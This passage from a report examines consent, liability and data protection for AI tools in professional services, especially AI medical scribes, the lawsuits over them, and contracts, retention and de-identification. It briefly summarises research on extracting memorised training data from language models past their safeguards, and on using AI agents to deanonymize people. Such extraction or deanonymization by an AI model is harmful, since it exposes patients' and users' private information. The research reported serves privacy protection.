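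The American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.8(h) bars lawyers from limiting their malpractice liability in advance unless the client has an independent lawyer for that agreement. Someone who hires a divorce lawyer without separate counsel therefore cannot sign away claims over AI errors in the engagement letter. According to the official commentary, such agreements weaken the lawyer's incentive to do careful work, and clients can seldom judge them before a dispute arises. California bans advance limits altogether. Elsewhere, a large company's in-house lawyers can probably act as its independent advisers, so it can validly agree to a limit more easily than clients who are less able to protect themselves.

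A lawyer can also reduce liability for AI errors by narrowing the job, even though a client's consent to the AI tool does not reduce it. Under Model Rule 1.2, a client may agree to a limited service if the limit is reasonable and the client gives informed consent. For a lower fee, a company might agree that an AI tool will read 5,000 leases and that lawyers will check only the ones it flags. If the tool misses a clause in a lease it did not flag, the firm can argue that checking that lease was never its job. The commentary to Rule 1.8 allows agreements about scope unless they leave the lawyer with almost no duties. It also allows clauses that send malpractice claims to arbitration, a private process without a jury, if the client understands them.

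### The lawsuits over AI scribes

Patients have sued at least four groups of US health care providers for recording visits without proper consent. All four cases involve Abridge's AI scribe. The account below comes mostly from the plaintiffs, since the providers have said little publicly in response.

Jose Saucedo learned from his medical notes that a Sharp HealthCare clinic in San Diego had recorded his July 2025 appointment, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*. He sued in the county's Superior Court that November and asked to represent other Sharp patients. De Marco reports in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* that Saucedo alleges Sharp had used an AI scribe since April without telling patients or letting them decline.

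Saucedo also alleges that Abridge's software automatically put false statements into patients' charts. According to the suit, the notes recorded that patients "were advised" of the recording and "consented", even when nobody had asked them. Neither Sharp nor Saucedo's lawyers would discuss the allegation with de Marco. Health Exec's *Lawsuit claims clinic used AI to record patient conversations without consent* describes it slightly differently, saying the clinic marked down consent instead of asking for it. If the allegation is true, no one necessarily lied about a particular patient, because a template that adds the same sentence to every note would have the same effect.

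Most patients would find it hard to disprove a false sentence of this kind. The audio might show whether the doctor asked, but Saucedo says Sharp told him the vendor could delete it after about a month. Patients may not be able to get the audio in time, or at all, as the Washington State ruling Henry reported illustrates. After deletion, a court would have the chart and the memories of the doctor and patient. But a provider weakens its own defence by adding the sentence automatically, because one patient who proves it false casts doubt on the same sentence in every other patient's chart.

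Saucedo's lawyers rely on California's recording law and on its Confidentiality of Medical Information Act, which they say required written authorisation before Sharp sent identifiable information to an outside company. They argue that capturing the audio and sending it out for transcription is enough for liability, even if no person at the vendor listened, according to Fisher Phillips' *New Class Action Targets Healthcare AI Recordings* (2025). The confidentiality act has an exception for companies that process medical data on a provider's behalf, so Sharp may have a good defence to that claim even without consent. The exception does not help with the recording claim. The case was still open when a second suit followed in 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent*.

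In April 2026, the law firm Potter Handy filed the second suit, *Washington v. Sutter Health*, against Sutter Health and MemorialCare in a federal court in northern California. Three patients allege that nobody gave them clear notice of the recording or of its transmission to outside servers. Their lawyers add that Abridge may review or use recordings for purposes such as quality assurance and improving its models, but they plead this "upon information and belief", meaning they suspect it but cannot yet prove it. They also point to benefits for the health systems, including help capturing more billable services.

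The claims under California law depend on whether the patients consented. The federal Wiretap Act claim is weaker because the doctor's own consent probably defeats it, unless the health systems recorded the patients in order to commit a crime or another legal wrong. Alston & Bird stressed after the filing that the case was at an early stage and that no court had tested the allegations.

The third suit is a class action in Pennsylvania, another all-party consent state, over Allegheny Health Network's use of Abridge. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reported on it in November. The network's account of its practice differs from the plaintiffs'. When it introduced the scribe in 2025, a doctor told the local CBS station that 400 clinicians in more than 40 specialties were using it, and CBS News' *Allegheny Health Network teams with Pittsburgh-based AI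 company to advance documentation* added that this was "with the patients' permission, of course". The case may depend on whether patients had given that permission.

The Allegheny arrangement also goes beyond note-taking. The network's parent, Highmark Health, owns a health insurer as well as hospitals, and Abridge's (2025) announcement described work with Highmark on getting insurance approval for treatment during the conversation. A patient's consent to note-taking would not obviously cover this, just as it would not obviously cover a scribe that starts screening voices for depression.

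The fourth defendant is Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio. A mother suing as Jane Doe alleges in a federal complaint that the hospital recorded her children's visits, which included mental health care, without telling the family "before or during the visit", according to WHIO's *Dayton Children’s Hospital faces lawsuit over AI recording tool* (2026). Van Alstin (2026) reports in *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* that she also alleges that Abridge used patients' conversations to improve its products, and that some parents who were told about the scribe were not told about this use. The hospital told Van Alstin that it strongly disputes the allegations and that its tools are secure and comply with HIPAA. Van Alstin writes that the suit already has class-action status, but a court is very unlikely to have granted that so soon after the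 filing.

Ohio requires only one party's consent to record a conversation, so the doctor's own decision to record will probably defeat a simple recording claim. However, in Biddle v. Warren General Hospital (1999), the state's Supreme Court allowed patients to sue a hospital that discloses their medical information without authority. Consent would permit the disclosure, but without it the family would still have to persuade the court that sending audio to a contracted vendor counts as an unauthorised disclosure, which is harder than showing that nobody asked for consent.

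### What a consent record is worth

California allows a person recorded without consent to claim $5,000 per violation, or three times their actual loss if that is more. The confidentiality act adds $1,000 for each patient whose information a provider negligently releases, and the patient does not have to prove any loss. Saucedo's lawyers estimate that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. They count patients, not visits, so the lowest total assumes one recording per patient.

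| Assumption | Calculation | Maximum damages |
|---|---|---|
| One recorded visit per patient | 100,000 × $5,000 | $500 million |
| Two visits per patient, each a separate violation | 200,000 × $5,000 | $1 billion |
| Negligent release proved as well | 100,000 × $1,000 | $100 million more |
| Doctors asked 95 per cent of patients | 5,000 × $5,000 | $25 million |

These are maximums based on one side's estimate. A court would first have to let the patients sue as a group, and most class actions end in a settlement far below the maximum. But even a settlement at 1 per cent of $500 million would cost the health system $5 million, plus its own legal fees.

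Asking patients takes little time relative to the money at stake. If a doctor spends two minutes explaining the scribe to each patient, asking 100,000 patients takes about 3,300 hours. If one in five declines, doctors write 20,000 notes without the scribe, which takes another 500 to 2,000 hours if the scribe would have saved the 1.5 to 6 minutes a visit that New Zealand doctors expected. The total is about 3,800 to 5,300 hours, so avoiding even the $5 million settlement would be worth roughly $940 to $1,300 per hour. Avoiding the statutory maximum would be worth about a hundred times as much.

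By the same arithmetic, providers have a reason to ask for consent and keep a record of it, but much less reason to explain the details. Abridge suggests that doctors mention "a tool that records our conversation to help me write my clinical note" and ask if that is acceptable, which takes about 15 seconds. This leaves out the company, the storage and any secondary use, but it probably satisfies California's recording law because the patient knows about the recording and agrees to it. Judging by the New York survey, a clinic that gave a fuller description would probably get more refusals, so it would lose more of the time the scribe saves and gain little extra protection against the $5,000 claim.

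Claims about disclosure could change that calculation. Alston & Bird read the Sutter suit as a challenge to relying on general privacy notices, implied consent and informal remarks by clinicians, and note that the confidentiality act prescribes the content and font size of a written authorisation. If courts decide that clinics need this authorisation before sending audio to a vendor, the 15-second question will no longer be enough. Clinics would probably respond with a longer form. The evidence on consent forms gives little reason to expect that patients would understand more as a result, though they could find out the vendor's name.

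Large potential damages can also make courts cautious. In 2011 a thief stole a Sutter Health computer containing the records of about four million patients, who could in theory have claimed $1,000 each, about $4 billion in total. In Sutter Health v. Superior Court (2014), a California appeal court ended the case because the plaintiffs had not alleged that anyone looked at the records. Patients suing over AI scribes face a related problem, since normally only software reads the transcript.

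### Consent as a defence for website trackers

Lawyers have already argued many of these issues in suits about website trackers. A tracking pixel is code that reports what visitors do on a website to a company such as Meta, which can use the information for advertising. Visitors have sued website operators under the same recording and confidentiality laws, and the operators often answer that the visitors agreed to a privacy policy. Fisher Phillips and Alston & Bird both advise businesses that face this kind of claim, and Alston & Bird expects the tactics used in the tracker suits to carry over to suits about scribes.

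Consent has worked well as a defence where the information was not obviously sensitive. In April 2025 a federal judge in California permanently dismissed a suit against the video game company Ubisoft, finding that consent defeated every claim, according to Inside Class Actions, a blog by lawyers at Covington & Burling. A year later another judge dismissed Timothee v. Meta, in which visitors to food bank websites complained that Meta had received their addresses and information about their interest in food assistance. The judge considered Meta's policies, although the plaintiffs had not attached them to their complaint, and found that the plaintiffs had agreed to them. The policies disclose that Meta collects information from other websites. Inside Class Actions notes that the judge also thought the plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged that Meta received sensitive information, and allowed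 them to try again.

Food bank visitors may well disagree about what is sensitive. The ruling also shows how little consent can mean in a tracker case. Visitors had accepted a social media company's terms, perhaps years earlier, and the court counted that as consent when they looked for food on a charity's website. As in the Heppner case, the court did not require them to have read the terms.

Health care websites have had less success. In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a claim that the pharmacy company Express Scripts let Meta collect health information without consent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Express Scripts Loses Bid to Dismiss Meta Pixel Wiretap Suit* (2026). In Pennsylvania, Warren General Hospital must face a wiretap claim and six others over its trackers, Law360's *Pa. Hospital Must Face Bulk Of Website Pixel Tracking Row* reports. These rulings only let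 the cases continue, because judges at this stage assume the plaintiffs' factual claims are true.

Some patients lose for reasons unrelated to consent. Inside Class Actions' *Pennsylvania Court Dismisses WESCA Suit Alleging Use of Analytics Tools* (2026) describes a claim that a health care provider had shared what patients typed into its search bar. The court dismissed the claim because the plaintiffs had described the information only in general terms, such as diagnoses and symptoms. Patients suing over a scribe should find it easier to give details, because they know which appointment the doctor recorded and what they talked about.

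In February 2025, a federal judge ruled that a link to the terms on Allegheny Health Network's website did not bind a patient to arbitration in a suit over Meta's tracker, according to Law360's page tracking the case, *W. W. v. Allegheny Health Network* (2023). An AI scribe notice that patients can reach only through a link on a clinic's website may be equally weak evidence of agreement.

The most important recent ruling for hospitals is Doe v. Adventist Health System/West, from a California appeal court on 24 July 2026. Patients had filled in a health questionnaire on Adventist's website, and each form produced a report with its own web address. They allege trackers sent the full addresses to Meta and Google. The trial court had refused to let the patients sue as a class. Horvitz & Levy's *Class certification warranted for hospital's alleged use of tracking-pixel software* (2026) explains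 that the appeal court reversed that decision for the questionnaire because the trackers had treated every form the same way. For the hospital's patient portal, the court allowed a class for the wiretapping claim but not for the medical confidentiality claim, because the addresses differed from patient to patient and some may not have contained medical information.

Without deciding whether Adventist broke the law, the appeal court held that one question could be answered for the whole class: whether an algorithm's processing of medical data counts as unauthorised viewing or access. The scribe suits raise the same question. If the answer is yes, health systems could no longer rely on the reasoning that protected Sutter in 2014, at least where a company's software has processed the records.

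How a clinic asks for consent may also affect whether patients can sue together. A poster or standard form is the same for everyone, so a court can judge it once. When doctors ask aloud, some patients agree, some are told nothing and some are in too much pain to listen, so a health system can argue that each case needs its own hearing. Perversely, an inconsistent practice could protect the provider better than a uniformly bad one. If every chart automatically includes a sentence saying the patient consented, suing together might be easier, because patients could point to a single cause for all the false records.

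### How signing affects complaints

Clients may also think they give up more rights by signing than they do. Meirav Furth-Matzkin and Roseanna Sommers (2020), in *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine-Print Fraud*, asked people to judge stories in which a seller lies to a customer, who then signs a contract without reading it. The contract contradicts the lie. The law often lets a customer escape an agreement obtained by fraud, and respondents with legal training tended to expect this. Lay respondents tended to think the customer had consented and a court would enforce the written terms.

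The fine print also made people less inclined to sue, complain or warn others about the seller. When Furth-Matzkin and Sommers told respondents about consumer protection law, this shifted their views but did not fully undo the effect. The signature seems to have persuaded people that the customer was to blame for not reading the fine print.

The experiments concerned invented purchases, not medical or legal services, and what people say they would do about a dishonest seller may not predict what they do after a leak. Still, the mistake participants made would matter a great deal for AI consent. A patient who signed a scribe form and later finds the transcript online may assume that the form rules out a claim, when it left any negligence claim intact. The risk is greater if the form contains a waiver that no court would enforce, because the patient has no reason to know that. A clinic could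 counter this by adding a sentence to the form saying that signing does not give up any right to complain or to claim compensation for careless handling.

### Consent law as a source of claims

There is a strong case that consent laws have protected patients here. Saucedo has a claim worth pursuing only because California requires everyone's agreement to a recording and sets a sum of money owed when it is missing. He does not have to show that anyone misused the recording. In most of the country, a patient whose doctor records in secret would have no such claim. The consent requirement also seems to have helped him discover the recording, since he learned of it from his notes, which the suit alleges contained the disputed sentence.

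Patients also do not give up $5,000 by agreeing to be recorded. The money is due only if the provider records without permission, so a patient who refuses, and whose doctor respects the answer, has no claim either. A provider that avoids paying by asking has done what the law is meant to achieve, and in this view "moving liability" describes the law working. The criticism is fair only where the record of consent does not match what happened in the room, or where a clinic asks in a way that hardly informs anyone.

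Fixed damages also make it practical to sue over small harms. Simpson explains in *Dressing old laws in class-action suits* that privacy harms are often small and spread over many people, so a class action lets them share the cost of a case and impose a larger penalty. Few lawyers would sue for one patient who was uneasy that a visit for a sore throat was recorded. Fisher Phillips also says plaintiffs see these cases as high-value opportunities, so lawyers may choose cases for the size of the class rather than the seriousness of the harm. A class settlement may pay the same small amount to a patient whose therapy session went to a vendor as to one who discussed a flu jab.

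Legislators can take away private plaintiffs' right to bring these claims. Inside Class Actions describes amendments to California's privacy law under which only the state Attorney General could bring one type of claim over website tracking. A similar change for recordings would keep the duty to ask for consent but remove most of the financial liability for breaching it.

There is little evidence that the suits have changed providers' behaviour. After Saucedo sued, Paul Sisson of the San Diego Union-Tribune asked other providers in the county about their practices and reported the answers in *Does AI belong in the exam room?*. UC San Diego Health said it gets written consent every year and spoken consent from everyone in the room at every visit. Rady Children's Hospital said clinicians in its small pilot had to get consent first, and Kaiser Permanente said its care teams were supposed to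 ask patients and anyone with them. Scripps Health would not discuss the subject, and two other providers did not reply.

These answers describe policies after the suit, and Sisson had no earlier answers to compare them with. The providers also knew why a reporter was asking. UC San Diego uses a yearly form and also asks patients at each visit, which is close to what the evidence on repeated requests supports, but this practice may well predate the suit. The Markup reported that a Kaiser doctor turned on a scribe without asking the patient, despite Kaiser's policy. The Sutter and MemorialCare plaintiffs say their visits took place in the six months before April 2026, so if their account is right, some of these recordings may have been made after the Sharp suit was in the news.

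Law firms' advice is better evidence of the pressure on providers. Alston & Bird suggest that health systems check how they obtain, document and honour consent, and what their vendor contracts allow on data retention, secondary use and model training. This advice goes beyond paperwork, because a hospital that renegotiates its contract to forbid training protects every patient, including those who never understood the consent request. It is unknown whether hospitals follow the advice. A researcher could find out by comparing contracts signed before and after November 2025, or by comparing a sample of charts that record consent with the audio before the vendor deletes it.

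### Who bears the risk

The vendor has so far borne little of the legal risk. Although Abridge's software is central to the case against Sutter and MemorialCare, the plaintiffs did not sue Abridge. Like most scribe companies, Abridge leaves consent to its customers, and the clinician approves every note, so providers are responsible for both missing consent and mistakes in the note. A hospital's contract may require the vendor to reimburse it, but patients cannot see those contracts, and a small clinic that accepts standard terms is unlikely to get such a promise.

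Vendors can also be sued. In Ambriz v. Google (2025), a federal judge in California allowed people to sue Google over AI software that processed their calls to other companies' customer service lines. The judge thought it enough, at that stage, that Google was capable of using the calls for its own purposes. On this reasoning, a vendor with the right to train on recordings faces more legal risk than one whose contract rules it out.

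Professionals who work alone are the most exposed to liability. A health system normally pays for claims over its employees' work, and it can afford lawyers to write the consent procedure. Most of the Toronto doctors had tried scribes on their own initiative. A doctor in California who did the same would be personally responsible for getting consent, and malpractice insurance may not cover fixed damages for an unlawful recording. Lawyers and tax preparers in small firms are in a similar position when they use a chatbot from a personal account.

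The effect of consent on the client is clearest when something goes wrong later. The table shows roughly what a patient in California could claim after a recorded visit.

| What happens | Recorded without consent | Recorded with consent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing goes wrong | $5,000 | Nothing |
| The transcript leaks although everyone took reasonable care | $5,000, or three times the loss if greater | Nothing |
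| The transcript leaks through the provider's carelessness | The same, plus a negligence claim | $1,000, compensation for the loss, or both |

A patient who did not consent has to prove only that the recording was made, while one who consented has to prove that someone was careless and, for the $1,000, probably also that an outsider saw the information. Both are hard to prove when the transcript passed through a clinic, a vendor and a cloud company and the leak is discovered years later. If nobody was careless, or the patient cannot show who was, the patient bears the whole loss. The scribe benefits the patient, who gets a more attentive doctor, but it also benefits the provider and the vendor, who bear less of this remaining risk.

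A company hiring a law firm can negotiate how liability is divided, which a patient at a reception desk can hardly do. The company can require the firm to pay for any leak from an AI tool the firm chooses, even if the firm was not careless. The firm then has a reason to look for a vendor that will accept some of the cost.

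## Technical and contractual limits on the data

A contract that forbids a vendor to train on recordings protects patients whether or not they read the consent form before signing it. So does deleting recordings quickly or using software that never sends them out of the clinic. Each of these limits can fail, however, and patients can seldom tell when one has.

### Contracts that forbid training

A no-training clause is a vendor's promise to use a client's data only to deliver the service. The Ontario Medical Association's *AI Scribe Guidance Tips* advises doctors to get that promise in the contract. The contract should also require the vendor to share patient information only with the doctor, keep recordings and transcripts for at most 30 days, and certify its compliance every year. The tips still allow commercial use of de-identified data if the doctor's public privacy policy mentions it.

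In parts of Canada, the law rules out most vendor training. The law firm BLG (2026) compared the positions of three provincial privacy regulators. Ontario allows uses of data beyond providing the service only with valid consent or if the risk of re-identification is "very low", and its privacy commissioner thinks audio almost never meets that standard. British Columbia's commissioner usually regards voice data as personal information even after de-identification. Alberta lets vendors use health information only for purposes that the clinic has authorised. *The Rise of AI Scribes*, by the law firm Aird & Berlis, adds that a patient's express consent does not make an unreasonable use of health information valid.

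A clause can also be written for the wrong law or go out of date. Saskatchewan's privacy commissioner, whose checklist Atiku analysed, warns that vendors drafted many Canadian scribe contracts around a federal privacy law rather than the province's own. The commissioner also advises clinics to look for terms that permit secondary use, and to expect vendors to find new uses for the data as their products gain functions.

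### What models keep from their training data

A ban on training matters because a language model can memorise parts of its training text and later reproduce them. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) summarises the early research. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that prompts could extract sensitive information from a large model. They later found that memorisation increases with the size of the model, the number of times a passage appears in the training data, and the amount of surrounding text in the prompt. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues extracted gigabytes of training data from several models and got past ChatGPT's safeguards.

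Commercial models have since gained more protection, but it is incomplete. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four of them for *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). They recovered copyrighted text from all four, including almost entire books from one, though most attempts produced a tenth of the book or less. The experiment shows that safeguards do not reliably stop models from reproducing memorised text. It gives little idea of how often a model memorises one patient's words, because a famous novel appears online many times, whereas a consultation normally enters the training data once, if at all.

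The closest evidence on patients comes from Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*. They further trained an existing nine-billion-parameter model on 378,035 identifiable notes about 26,948 patients from 192 US family practices. They then gave it different amounts of information and asked it to write notes about particular patients.

Someone who knew only public facts, such as a patient's age, job and marital status, learned almost nothing. On average, 4.8 per cent of each generated note matched the patient's real notes word for word. When the prompt contained the patient's name, date of birth, last visit date, doctor and clinic, 95.9 per cent of the generated notes contained at least one passage copied from the patient's records, and these drew on an average of 2.8 different notes. An appointment reminder contains most of the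 same details, so a spouse or a billing clerk could write that prompt.

The generated notes also revealed diagnoses. Ronaghi and colleagues scored how well the notes separated patients with a condition from those without it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given the appointment details, the model scored 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. For similar patients whose notes it had never seen, it scored 0.62 for abortion and 0.50 for HIV, which is no better than guessing. The model had learned these facts from the patients' own records.

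Of the memorised text, 36 per cent was harmless template wording, such as a list of symptoms the patient did not have. Doctors often paste an old note into a new one, which makes the problem worse by repeating the same private passage in the training data. The experiment was close to a worst case because the notes still carried names, every patient had at least one sensitive diagnosis, and the model had none of the later training that teaches a chatbot to refuse requests. A vendor that mixes de-identified transcripts into a much larger collection would probably expose far less. Ronaghi and colleagues present their figures as proof that such leaks can happen, not as an estimate of how often they do.

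Counting all matching text as memorised can overstate memorisation, because a good model can guess common phrases. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) had a model complete passages from Wikipedia. It reproduced 10-token endings (tokens are words or word fragments) from articles outside its training data about 24 per cent as often as from articles inside it, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were lucky guesses. Ronaghi and colleagues counted only matches of at least 30 tokens and compared diagnoses with those of patients outside the training data, so their findings are harder to explain as lucky guesses.

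Cooper and colleagues also found that a model can memorise text but be so unlikely to produce it that no realistic number of attempts would extract it. A vendor that tries and fails to extract patients' words has therefore not proved that the model hasn't memorised them, though words that nobody can extract do patients little harm. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) proposes tests that separate memorisation of one patient's data from general medical knowledge. A contract could require a vendor to run tests like these before it releases any model trained on client data. Forbidding the training is simpler and doesn't depend on how well the vendor tests.

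### Whether the promises hold

Outsiders have seldom checked what vendors do. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province had approved 20 AI scribe vendors for its health professionals. Eleven had supplied no outside audit report or security certificate, and five had supplied neither a threat assessment nor a privacy assessment, though all 20 had declared that they had the necessary documents. The province also relied on the vendors' own statements that the data stayed in Canada. Supply Ontario's *Tender-20123*, which describes the programme, presents the security criteria as a way to make sure vendors follow best practice.

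The auditors reviewed paperwork, not vendors' servers. Their report is evidence that nobody had verified the vendors' promises, but it does not show that any vendor broke one. Even good paperwork proved less than it seems to. One common document is the SOC 2 Type 2 report, for which an outside auditor tests a company's security controls over a period of time. The province's evaluators checked whether these reports arrived on time and whether they noted exceptions, but not whether they covered risks specific to AI.

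The same audit found that a promise not to train on users' data depended on which browser they used. Ontario's civil servants may use Microsoft Copilot Chat. Under the province's agreement, their prompts are deleted after a time, Microsoft cannot view them, and they are excluded from training. These protections switch on automatically in Microsoft's own browser, where staff are already signed in. Staff who opened the chatbot in Chrome or Firefox without signing in could lose the protections without noticing.

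Most staff were not using the protected tool. Between April and August 2025, it accounted for 6 per cent of their use of generative AI websites, and other popular chatbots made up the rest. The province has since blocked high-risk AI sites. These were civil servants, but a law firm could fail its clients in the same way if it paid for a tool that never trains on inputs while its associates pasted contracts into the chatbot they use at home.

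### How long copies last

Keeping data for only a short time limits the damage from any later theft, leak or misuse. Official retention periods vary. NHS Scotland wants patient data from recorded sessions "automatically deleted" unless there is a legal or operational need to keep it. The Royal Devon health service in England tells patients that their information is not kept once the documentation is complete. Manitoba instructs clinics to set retention to 30 days, which is also the OMA's maximum.

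The hypothetical clinic with 22,000 appointments a year makes about 60 recordings per calendar day, so the number a thief could find at any moment depends on the retention period.

| Retention setting | Example | Recordings held at any time |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted when the note is finished | Royal Devon | About 100, if doctors finish the same day |
| 14 days | UCLA Health | About 840 |
| 30 days | Manitoba | About 1,800 |
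| Up to 90 days | Microsoft's Dragon Copilot | Up to 5,400 |

Cutting retention from 90 days to 14 therefore removes about 85 per cent of what a one-off thief could take. It helps less against an intruder who stays unnoticed. An intruder who copies every new recording for 60 days gets another 3,600 under any of these settings, for a total of about 9,000 with 90-day retention and 4,500 with 14-day retention.

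Deletion rules also have gaps. "Operational" need is a broad exception, and a doctor who leaves a draft unsigned for a week may delay deletion of the audio by a week. Each clinic in Manitoba has to choose the 30-day setting. A vendor may delete the audio and keep the transcript, which contains the same words. Backups may last longer than the originals, and a court can order a company to stop deleting data. Clinics also have to decide whether they need the extra copies. Aird & Berlis point out that a transcript and a summary of the same visit may contradict each other, which is a reason to keep only one.

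Some providers offer zero retention, which means their servers store nothing after processing a request. This is the strongest limit on retention, but the data still pass through the provider's computers. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, a review of health care applications, notes that a model holds the conversation in memory while it works. Those temporary copies could expose whole consultations if engineers capture them while fixing a fault.

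### Removing identifying details

Professionals can also remove names and other identifiers before they enter data into an AI tool. A lawyer might replace the parties to a supply contract with "Buyer" and "Seller" and keep the list of real names on the firm's own computer. If the provider leaks the file, a stranger learns the terms of the deal but not who made it. Removing identifiers takes little effort and works even if the provider breaks its promises, so it is one of the few measures that the professional fully controls.

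Removing identifiers is harder with long records. The usual US standard for health data, HIPAA's Safe Harbor, lists the types of identifier to remove, including names, detailed addresses and most dates. People cannot read millions of notes, so software removes the identifiers, and its accuracy varies. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a test on nursing notes in which one trained model found only 39 per cent of the names, while older tools that look words up in dictionaries found 97 per cent. The model had been trained on different notes, so a clinic should test a tool on its own records before relying on it.

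Such tests can overstate the software's accuracy because they compare its output with notes that people have marked up by hand, and people can miss identifiers too. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) reports identifiers that both the software and the people had missed. Software can also remove clinical information along with the identifiers, which is dangerous if a doctor then relies on the result. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025) examines this problem in language models.

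Even if every identifier on the Safe Harbor list were removed, the rest of a patient's story could still reveal who they are. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Paradox of De-identification* that Safe Harbor suits tables of data but overlooks the clues in ordinary prose. For example, a patient might mention being the only pharmacist in a small town and having twins who play ice hockey. None of these facts is on the list, but a neighbour would recognise the patient at once.

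AI has made that kind of recognition easier for strangers too. In December 2025, Anthropic published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about how they use AI. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), Li used AI agents with web search to match scientists' descriptions of their projects to published papers, and identified 6 of 24 scientists. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Paleka and colleagues repeated the attempt on 33 scientists who had talked about past research. Their agent named 11 people, and they judged 9 of the names correct, though they could not fully confirm them.

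Lermen and colleagues then tested an agent on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News, whose identities they knew because the users had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links and other direct identifiers and gave the agent a summary of each person's posts. It correctly identified 226 of them, and 90 per cent of the names it gave were right. The agent cost between $1 and $4 per profile, for work that might take a human investigator hours.

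These people were easier targets than most patients. Scientists publish their work, and forum users who advertise their real names have little reason to hide. A retired patient with no online presence gives an agent less to match. But the transcript of a consultation often includes the patient's job, town, illness and family, and it may be longer than a forum profile. Someone who holds a second database can also match records without the open web. When Lermen and colleagues matched forum accounts against a set of LinkedIn profiles, they found 45.1 per cent of the true pairs, and 99 per cent of their matches were correct. An older technique found 0.1 per cent at the same accuracy. Solove's point about combined data applies here, and combining the data now costs a few dollars.

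Voice recordings are even harder to de-identify. Ontario's privacy commissioner, quoted by Atiku, warns that it may be "virtually impossible", because software can recognise a speaker and infer personal characteristics from the sound alone. According to McCarthy Tétrault's *AI Scribes and Privacy Risks*, British Columbia's commissioner tells health care providers to examine vendors' claims carefully, since "de-identified" has no standard definition. A clinic should therefore ask whether a vendor keeps audio, transcripts or only extracted facts, and which of them the vendor calls de-identified.

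De-identification is still worth doing because it stops a vendor's employees from casually recognizing people and makes a stolen file less useful to a thief who wants names. But it is a weak basis for letting a vendor keep the data indefinitely, because each improvement in search makes it easier to identify people in old files, and nobody can recall those files.

### Who can open the files

Access controls decide which people and programs can open a file, and logs record who did. They protect clients from the professional's own colleagues as well as from outsiders. They matter more now that AI tools search a firm's whole collection of documents and pass relevant passages to the model. If the search doesn't check the user's permissions, a lawyer may see material from a case they are walled off from, which worried the ABA's committee. The State Bar of California gives a similar warning about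 AI agents. In a clinic, weak separation between sessions could show one patient's details in another patient's conversation.

An ordinary lapse can defeat other safeguards, as a breach at an Ontario hospital shows. In September 2024, a former staff member's unapproved AI transcription tool recorded a meeting where staff discussed patients, then automatically sent notes to current and former staff. The hospital had no contract with the vendor to enforce, and no consent form could have helped the patients, who were not at the meeting. Closing the departing employee's accounts and keeping unknown software out of meetings would probably have prevented the breach.

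Logs help only after data has been shared, and only if they record what was shared. Ontario's government could see which AI websites its staff visited but not what they uploaded. A useful log for a law firm would record which client's file went to which tool, and when, so that the firm could tell the client exactly what a leak had exposed.

### Models on the professional's own machines

A professional can avoid the vendor by running a model locally, on a computer that the practice controls. Developers release some models for anyone to download, and Ronaghi and colleagues trained one of these without any clinical text leaving a secure computing environment. A small practice can run a model of that size on a good workstation, and speech recognition needs less computing power.

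Processing data on the practice's own computer removes the risks posed by the vendor's staff, contractors and terms of service. But the practice then has to encrypt the computer, install updates, restrict access and delete old files itself. A solo therapist with an unlocked laptop may protect clients less well than a large company would. The strongest models run only on their makers' servers, so notes written by a local model may contain more mistakes, and a mistake can harm a patient more than a leak.

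Running a model locally is also different from training it locally, because a clinic that trains its own model on years of notes creates a new copy of its patients' confidential information, as the family practice experiment showed. Anyone allowed to question the model might retrieve some of that information.

### One consultation, four set-ups

Suppose a patient sees a doctor about poor sleep and mentions heavy drinking since a separation and a fear of losing custody of a child. The consent form says, "My doctor may use an AI tool to help write my notes." The doctor could then use any of four tools.

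| Set-up | Who can reach the patient's words | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chatbot, to which the doctor uploads a transcript | The provider, within its own terms; anyone who gets into the doctor's personal account | Up to 18 months with Microsoft's consumer Copilot; indefinitely in a model, if training is on |
| Business service that does not train on inputs | The provider, within the contract; the clinic's administrators | As long as the clinic's policy sets, for example 30 days |
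| Scribe that deletes audio at once | The vendor, during the visit and until it deletes the transcript and draft | Hours, if the doctor signs the note that day and the vendor then deletes everything |
| Local model | The clinic's staff and whoever maintains its computers | Until the clinic deletes the files, which may be never |

These differences matter when the data is stolen or a lawyer demands it. If a thief breaks into the provider's systems six months later, the consumer chatbot still has the transcript, but the business service and the scribe have nothing. If the other parent's lawyer demands the material the next morning, the business service and the local computer still hold it, while the scribe may not. If a burglar steals the clinic's computer, the risk falls mainly on the patient whose doctor chose the local model.

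For a small practice, the third set-up is probably the safest, as long as the contract covers the transcript as well as the audio. A hospital with its own security staff could do better with the fourth. The first is hard to defend for any client, and the patient would not learn from the form that the doctor had chosen it.

None of the four governs what goes into the approved note. In *Evaluating privacy leakages in LLM-driven ambient clinical documentation*, Chim, Pearson and colleagues (2026) studied scribes that write other people's personal information into a patient's record when it doesn't belong there. They consider this a separate problem from memorised data and say it is largely untested. If the patient says that the former partner once attempted suicide, a scribe may add that to the note, where it will remain after every recording is gone. Only the doctor can take it out, when reading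 the draft before signing.

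## Duties, inspection and enforcement that do not rely on the client

Patients cannot inspect a vendor's servers, and the doctors who ask for their consent usually cannot either, but regulators, auditors and courts sometimes can. Governments have therefore also put duties on the organisations that hold confidential data. HHS, the US health department, openly chose this approach in 2002, when it dropped a plan to require patients' consent for the routine use of their records.

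### Why HIPAA does without consent

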